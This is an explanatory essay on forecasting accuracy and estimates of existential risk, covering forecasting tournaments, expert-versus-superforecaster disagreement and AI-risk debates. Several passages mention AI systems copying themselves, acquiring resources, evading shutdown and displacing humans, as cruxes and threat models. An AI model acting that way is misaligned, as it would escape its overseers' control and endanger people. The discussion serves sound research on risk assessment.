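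That is three times the figure for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. One likely reason is that people on Facebook vary more in ability than graduates who volunteer for a forecasting tournament. The tests were also longer and more varied. But the forecasting questions differed too, because people always had to predict the future value of something with a recorded history. That is fairly similar to some of the test tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers.

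The tests were better at identifying weak forecasters than at separating good ones from excellent ones. The institute's *Forecasting Proficiency Test* adds real forecasting questions to help make that second distinction. The whole test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on other questions. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as well as established superforecasters. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something usually happens) and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

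A newsletter post about an earlier version, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation, and that adding the forecasting questions raised this to over 60%. A sample of real forecasts therefore adds a lot of predictive power to reasoning tests.

### When experience teaches

Feedback lets researchers identify good forecasters, and it lets forecasters learn. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled firefighters and nurses, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions.

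First, the environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses. Second, the person needs enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn the cues. A fire commander who has seen hundreds of fires meets this condition.

Experience with misleading feedback can be worse than no experience. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor didn't wash their hands between patients and was infecting them.

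Speculative risks don't meet the second condition, because no one has made a hundred predictions about human extinction and learned which were wrong. They may meet the first, since there may be signs that distinguish a dangerous technology from a harmless one years in advance, but without outcomes it is very hard to establish which signs those are. A forecaster's confidence can't substitute for feedback. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive.

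They also warn that skill at one task may not extend to another. A financial analyst can be good at judging a company's prospects but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an AI researcher gets fast feedback on whether a change improves a model, but none on whether AI will destroy humanity. The researcher's knowledge is relevant to that risk, but success at improving models is weak evidence of skill at judging it.

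A forecaster estimating the risk of extinction can write out an argument rather than rely on intuition alone, and others can then check each step for mistakes in logic. But somebody still has to judge how likely the steps are, often without any record to go on. Formal models don't remove this problem. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the models' success to consistency, since a formula uses weak cues the same way every time. But researchers need a body of similar cases to build one.

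### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Kahneman and Klein thought that long-range political forecasting was essentially impossible. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that evidence on this is scarce, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score. Tetlock collected some that could be scored by asking small groups of forecasters, in 1988 and 1997, about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, the outcomes were all known.

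Tetlock asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test. He also asked, in 1997 only, where borders would move or regions would break away. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance. Of the 47 forecasters, 15 specialized in nuclear weapons and 9 in borders and secession. They spent about a minute on each country.

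The table compares their Brier scores (on the original scale, not the doubled one) with those of two simple rules. The "base rate" rule gives every country the frequency of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance:

| Subject | Years ahead | Assume no change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
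| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone easily did better than a constant forecast of 50%, but so did always predicting no change, so the base rate is a better standard. Measured against it, the nuclear specialists had real skill even at 25 years, when their error was half that of always predicting no change. They gave an average probability of 72% to the 25-year changes that happened, compared with 52% for non-experts. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts.

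Specialists were no better than other educated people at forecasting borders. Both groups' errors were about a third smaller than the base-rate rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about 12% smaller at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50% soon after 50 years. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve based on only three time points far beyond the last one.

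The nuclear result depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues describe the study as a reason to do better ones. They suggest that nuclear specialists had firmer principles to reason from. The engineering needed for a bomb is well understood, and forecasters can learn much about whether a country will build one by asking a few questions about its enemies, allies and weapons programme.

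The forecasters could at least follow the logic of accumulating risk. If the chance of an event is a constant 1% a year and the years are independent, its chance over a century is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

People who put the risk at 10% or more over five years mostly raised their estimates for later dates by less than this rule implies, though nuclear specialists came closest to it. Following the rule doesn't help a forecaster who starts from the wrong yearly risk.

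In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is the nearest thing in the study to a speculative risk. For the first ten years, nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. For the next hundred, the two groups gave 40% and 42%. There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the specialists got better scores. The comparison depended on that single outcome, and if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

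Forecasts varied with people's general view of nuclear deterrence. Those who thought it fragile gave higher chances of war, with a correlation of 0.55 for the ten-year estimates and 0.77 for the hundred-year ones. With only 34 people, the increase in correlation could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if forecasters rely more on their broad theories when they have less evidence. The specialists and the others had similar views of deterrence on average, so the specialists' expertise did little to settle the hundred-year question.

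### Selection, base rates and incentives

Superforecasters are identified by their record of accurate forecasts. Their continued success is good evidence that forecasting skill exists, but not that other able people have it. About a third of the superforecasters who took the Forecasting Proficiency Test scored outside its top quarter, so cleverness can't replace a record of accurate forecasts as evidence of skill.

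Tournament questions also tend to have useful base rates. Presidents lose office and countries default on their debts often enough for a forecaster to start from past frequencies. With a speculative risk, people disagree about which past events count as similar, and skill at using base rates can't settle that disagreement. Harford reports estimates that AI systems have become nearly as accurate as superforecasters on checkable questions, so the same limit applies to them.

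Brier scores are also a poor measure of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If it happens, their scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are almost equally bad even though the second forecaster thought it a hundred times less likely. If it doesn't happen, both scores are nearly perfect. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. This score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so if the catastrophe happened, the first forecaster would get a penalty of 4.6 and the second 9.2.

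Finally, tournaments reward people for being right. The Good Judgment Project paid participants the same whatever their accuracy, but it showed them their scores constantly and published the names of the top scorers. Someone who skewed a forecast to please a political party would have dropped in the rankings. Outside tournaments, people often gain more from loyalty than from accuracy. Mellers and colleagues describe how intelligence analysts, whose forecasts are often too vague to score, are tempted to correct for the last scandal. They warn too readily after missing an attack, as in 2001, and too reluctantly after a false alarm, as with Iraq's supposed weapons.

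People may therefore be fairer in a tournament than they are elsewhere. Harford cites work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. Those participants expected to find out who was right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity's survival, neither group changed the other's views much.

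## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with any particular view of long-term risks.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers in a summary of the AI results written with the institute, but the summary includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, not 80.

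Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organizers, called the experts a convenience sample. The institute wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, about 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have made the groups look more alike. Karger says some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

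### Four stages

In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers mixed the two groups. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

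All participants had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It also rewarded persuasion, with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

### What the two groups expected

A catastrophe, in the tournament's definition, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median estimates. For a particular risk, "experts" means specialists in that risk:

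| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed about asteroid impacts (last row), so the experts did not give higher numbers for everything. The past record provides a rough base rate for asteroid impacts. Participants had to rely more on argument for nuclear weapons and AI, and the groups disagreed about those risks.

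The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. A general view of how fragile the world is may have influenced all their estimates, much as the forecasters' views of deterrence were correlated with their estimates of nuclear war. Or they may have reasoned that advanced AI would make the other dangers worse, in which case the correlation is sensible.

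Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. At least three of the 29 AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.24% or less, below the superforecasters' median, while half of the experts put it at 3% or more.

It is also unclear how literally to take such small numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction from AI was 2%. It then showed them a list of events with known low probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest number, so they may have meant little more than "very unlikely". Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and most of the experts already had views on the question, so both should be less easily swayed, but the institute had not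 tested either group this way at the time of the interview.

The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

Discussion brought the groups only slightly closer. At the first stage, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger advises against drawing strong conclusions from even this change, because the statistical test treats the forecasts as independent although people had been working in teams, and news about AI may also have influenced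 the forecasts.

Dropout also makes the comparison harder, because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger believes those who left would not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

Some participants blamed the format. One commented on the announcement that their team was a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who wrote hasty notes that took effort to read and often took more than a week to reply. Karger, who followed the discussions, found some of them excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some discussions, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and neither would change their mind.

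Karger and colleagues suggest a less innocent explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody was about to prove them wrong. The researchers point out that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could other things. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually for a while and then very fast will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And a person can be wrong about what others think without being wrong about AI. To tell these explanations apart, the organizers would have needed to know what each participant hoped was true.

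### Paying people to predict one another

Few people in 2022 would work harder for a bonus payable in 2100, so the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Participants scored better the closer their predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

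The method assumes that predicting a careful group's considered view is a good way to reach the truth. The choice of group matters, since someone predicting a random New Yorker's answers might sensibly say 50% to everything. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 500 people simply to give forecasts, paid another 500 for accuracy, and paid another 500 for matching a panel of superforecasters. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

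This is good evidence that the method motivates people to make an effort. It is weaker evidence that the method makes forecasts about extinction accurate, because the test used short-range questions, on which superforecasters have a good record. If superforecasters are wrong about AI, the method rewards people for repeating their mistake.

In the tournament, better scores went with lower estimates of risk. The table compares each whole group with the fifth of its members who were best at predicting others:

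| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best 16 | All AI experts | Best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Hadshar thinks it plausible that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the risks, which would favour the lower estimates. But superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which may have given them an advantage unrelated to AI.

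The score may also reward low estimates automatically. Suppose participants assume that others think similarly to them. Someone who puts extinction at 0.3% will then predict the superforecasters' median closely, and someone who puts it at 10% will miss badly, although neither has any insight into other people. The most worried participants did overestimate everyone else's forecasts, as we would expect if they made this assumption. The top group also had only five experts, so their 0.24% deserves little weight in any case.

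### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

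Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly, which suits both rules. That doesn't make the rules a guide to catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe happens.

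Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out, so it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

On AI, nearly everyone did share one. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

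| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were clearly better, but it is hard to say by how much. If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But advances in language models contributed to all four outcomes, and if the outcomes amount to one event, the ratio is only between two and four.

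Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, far less than the median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were closer to the truth.

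### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use the accuracy scores to judge the long-range estimates. If the most accurate people had mostly given low estimates of extinction, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to favor their view.

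With a sample of 169 people, the tournament would probably have missed a true correlation weaker than about 0.15 in either direction. In a sample that size, chance alone produces a stronger correlation only 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for statistical significance. For the 29 AI experts alone, the equivalent correlation is about 0.37.

Luck in the scores makes real relationships harder to see as well. It takes 100 or more settled questions to pick out the very best forecasters reliably, and here there were 38. Suppose that skill accounts for 30% of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, and that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.25, similar to the one between intelligence and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is:

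0.25 × √0.3 ≈ 0.14

That is small enough to be mistaken for no correlation. Under the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.6 would have appeared as about 0.33, which a study of this size would almost certainly have detected. The result is therefore good evidence that skilled forecasters do not fall overwhelmingly on one side, but it is consistent with a modest tendency in either direction.

Over half of the participants were also superforecasters, whom researchers had already selected for accuracy. Superforecasters probably differ less in skill than people in general do, which weakens any correlation with skill.

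A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the two sides' short-range forecasts were too similar. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-range questions on which their medians differed much. If the worried had given an outcome a 12% chance and the unworried 10%, and it then happened, the odds in favour of the worried would be multiplied by only 1.2. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve, and in 2024 expected the results to be "muddled".

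The overall score also combines accuracy on AI with accuracy on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on AI alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would be based on four closely related outcomes, which are too few to rank people by.

The result weakens one common argument for the low estimates, that they come from better forecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other questions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. In this tournament they were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate participants were not noticeably less worried. The result also doesn't support the argument for the high estimates, that experts know more.

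### Newer forecasts of AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer questions, and the panel can track how opinions change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute returns to a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040.

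In the panel's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Their estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had estimated 0.35% and 5%, and superforecasters 0.01% and 0.73%.

The experts' estimate for 2050 is lower than it was in 2022, even though AI has improved faster than most people expected in the years since. This is probably more because the panel had different experts than because experts changed their minds. The organizers chose the new panel carefully, whereas many of the earlier experts came from a movement concerned about the risk. The choice of experts can evidently affect the estimate as much as anything that has happened in AI since 2022.

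Forecasts of AI progress have continued to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a selection of them with what happened. Todd, who had joined the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

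Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Expertise did not help with forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

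Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

### From AI progress to AI risk

The people who underestimated AI most also gave the lowest estimates of the danger, which is a good reason to trust those estimates less. According to Hadshar, one of the two central issues in the tournament's written arguments was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. Doubters argued that current methods might stop improving without new breakthroughs, and that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. Progress since 2022 has weakened both arguments.

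Superforecasters' own answers imply that they should now be more worried. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 of them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

The superforecasters' two risk estimates are also hard to reconcile with their forecasts of AI. If the risk is 1% given AGI by 2070, an overall risk of 0.225% implies at most about a 23% chance of AGI by then. Yet their median date for advanced AI was 2060. The definitions differ, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but the overall estimate looks too low even for someone who shares their other views.

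The same answers limit how far the correction should go. A typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still give only 1%, compared with the experts' 6% on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AI is powerful, which a score on a mathematics test can't settle. It concerns whether AI's goals will conflict with human interests, whether people will hand it control of critical systems, and whether it could or would kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places.

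Superforecasters may also be right that societies absorb new technology slowly. They gave a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while AI experts gave a 25% chance. The absence of large economic effects so far fits the slower view, but it is weak evidence because most people on both sides expected it. The climate results suggest that specialists may expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made the AI experts look accurate whether or not they understood the danger.

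A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't guarantee good judgment about risk either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the scale of the largest training runs. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. Nardo argues that extending trends works for predicting AI's abilities but not for predicting politics. The danger from AI depends partly on how governments and companies respond, so someone could predict benchmark results badly and the response well, or the reverse.

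The overall record is a good reason to raise a very low estimate, perhaps by a factor of about four, based on superforecasters' own answers. It is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' estimate. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large set of the tournament's questions can be scored. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

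Karger came to think that the tournament had asked too many questions and given too little structure to the arguments about them. The institute's next project covered only AI and had fewer participants, who had far more time to find out why they disagreed.

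## An eight-week exchange on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Opponents show that they can describe each other's position fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and followed it with a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

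All eleven skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Several had good public forecasting records.

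The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them later questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Between calls, they argued on a moderated forum. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

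The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions probably caused even less convergence than the medians suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. Only one of the six said the discussions were the reason, because they had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without immediately wiping people out.

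The skeptics' changes were tiny and went in both directions. One skeptic said on a call that they had about a 50% chance of changing their estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. An estimate should already reflect the changes a person expects to make to it, so this skeptic multiplied theirs by ten, to one in ten million.

### Understanding without agreement

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the two sides hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. For the skeptical side, concerned participants wrote that extinction would require several unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics described their own position in much the same way.

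The skeptics, in turn, listed the speed of AI progress, the commercial pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

Concerned participants said that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out this argument.

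Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because listing an opponent's arguments is easier than making them well enough to satisfy the opponent's own side, which is what Brand and Stafford asked their writers to do. The project also did more to inform the skeptics than the concerned group, so it is good evidence that these skeptics' low estimates were not due to never having heard the case for high ones, but weaker evidence that the concerned group had fully absorbed the case for low ones.

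Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI researchers in general. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But the survey can't show that learning about these ideas would make experts more concerned, since people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it.

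### How to score a crux

The two sides might also disagree because they expect different things from AI in the next few years. If so, their estimates should converge once they see what happens. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030.

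For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened. Those two numbers and the person's overall estimate imply a fourth. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and in that case she would put the risk at 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should be:

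(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

A crux has a high "value of information" if the person expects to learn a lot from the answer, taking account of how likely each answer is. Alice's crux gives her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, which would make it one of the concerned group's better cruxes. A question scores zero if no answer would change the person's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's notes on the data give the example of Eve, who put the risk at 3% and would leave it there whether or not AI came to play a large part in cyberattacks.

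A crux can be informative to both people and still not bring them together, so the researchers scored that separately, as the "value of discrimination". The best crux on this score was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030: that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. The table shows what the answer would do to a typical pair of participants, under the aliases the researchers gave them:

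| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into a single figure of about 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The gap that the pair should expect in 2030 is then:

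0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is 1 point less than the present gap, a reduction of just under 5%. The report's own figure is 5.35%, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For two estimates p and q, the measure works out as:

Disagreement = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The expected convergence comes mostly from Yael, who would worry less if 2030 arrived without such a finding. The median skeptic would also move a long way, from 0.1% to 1%, if testers found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would.

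The skeptics could not have consistently expected any crux to raise their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone who thought a larger rise was likely would have to raise their estimate now.

The 5% figure is for one question, and by 2030 people will know the answers to dozens. Together those answers might close much more of the gap, or hardly any more if they all reflect the same underlying progress in AI. We can't tell which from this study, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would respond to several events at once.

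Some widely discussed events were poor cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would have moved the median member of either group. The skeptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%, that AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including any of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. By the participants' own forecasts, that should leave the median skeptic's estimate of the risk at about 0.12% and lower the median concerned participant's slightly, to 20%.

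These conditional forecasts are fragile. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. They may have come to think the disasters would frighten governments into acting. Even after the longer exercise, one of them gave 90% and another 6%. Each group had only eleven people, so the ranking of most cruxes was also largely due to chance.

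### Waiting for one's own side

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers said that their own estimates had halved. The median skeptic would raise theirs to 1% if the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so they were partly forecasting their own future opinions.

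The groups trusted each other's authorities much less. The median skeptic would not have changed their estimate if the alignment researchers had changed their minds. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for changing might be no more convincing than their current ones. Most participants expected the researchers to keep their estimates. That would make concerned participants slightly more worried, while most skeptics would ignore it, so the question was likely to widen the disagreement between the groups.

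Rosenberg and colleagues think an innocent explanation for this is more likely than group loyalty. If people whose judgment you trust have all become more worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would worry you too. Relying on such people is reasonable as long as they react to evidence independently. If superforecasters are mostly waiting for one another to change their minds, and alignment researchers are doing the same, each group will react too slowly to evidence that it is wrong.

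### The next thousand years

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement, although the two sides agreed about when AI would become powerful. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

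At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in well-being, which they defined as people in the typical country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. The answers were much closer than those about existential catastrophe:

| When AI causes one of these harms | Skeptics | Concerned |
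|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within the thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the skeptics put the chance of severe harm at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. (The skeptics' other three medians add up to nearly 40%, but they come from separate questions.) The groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450.

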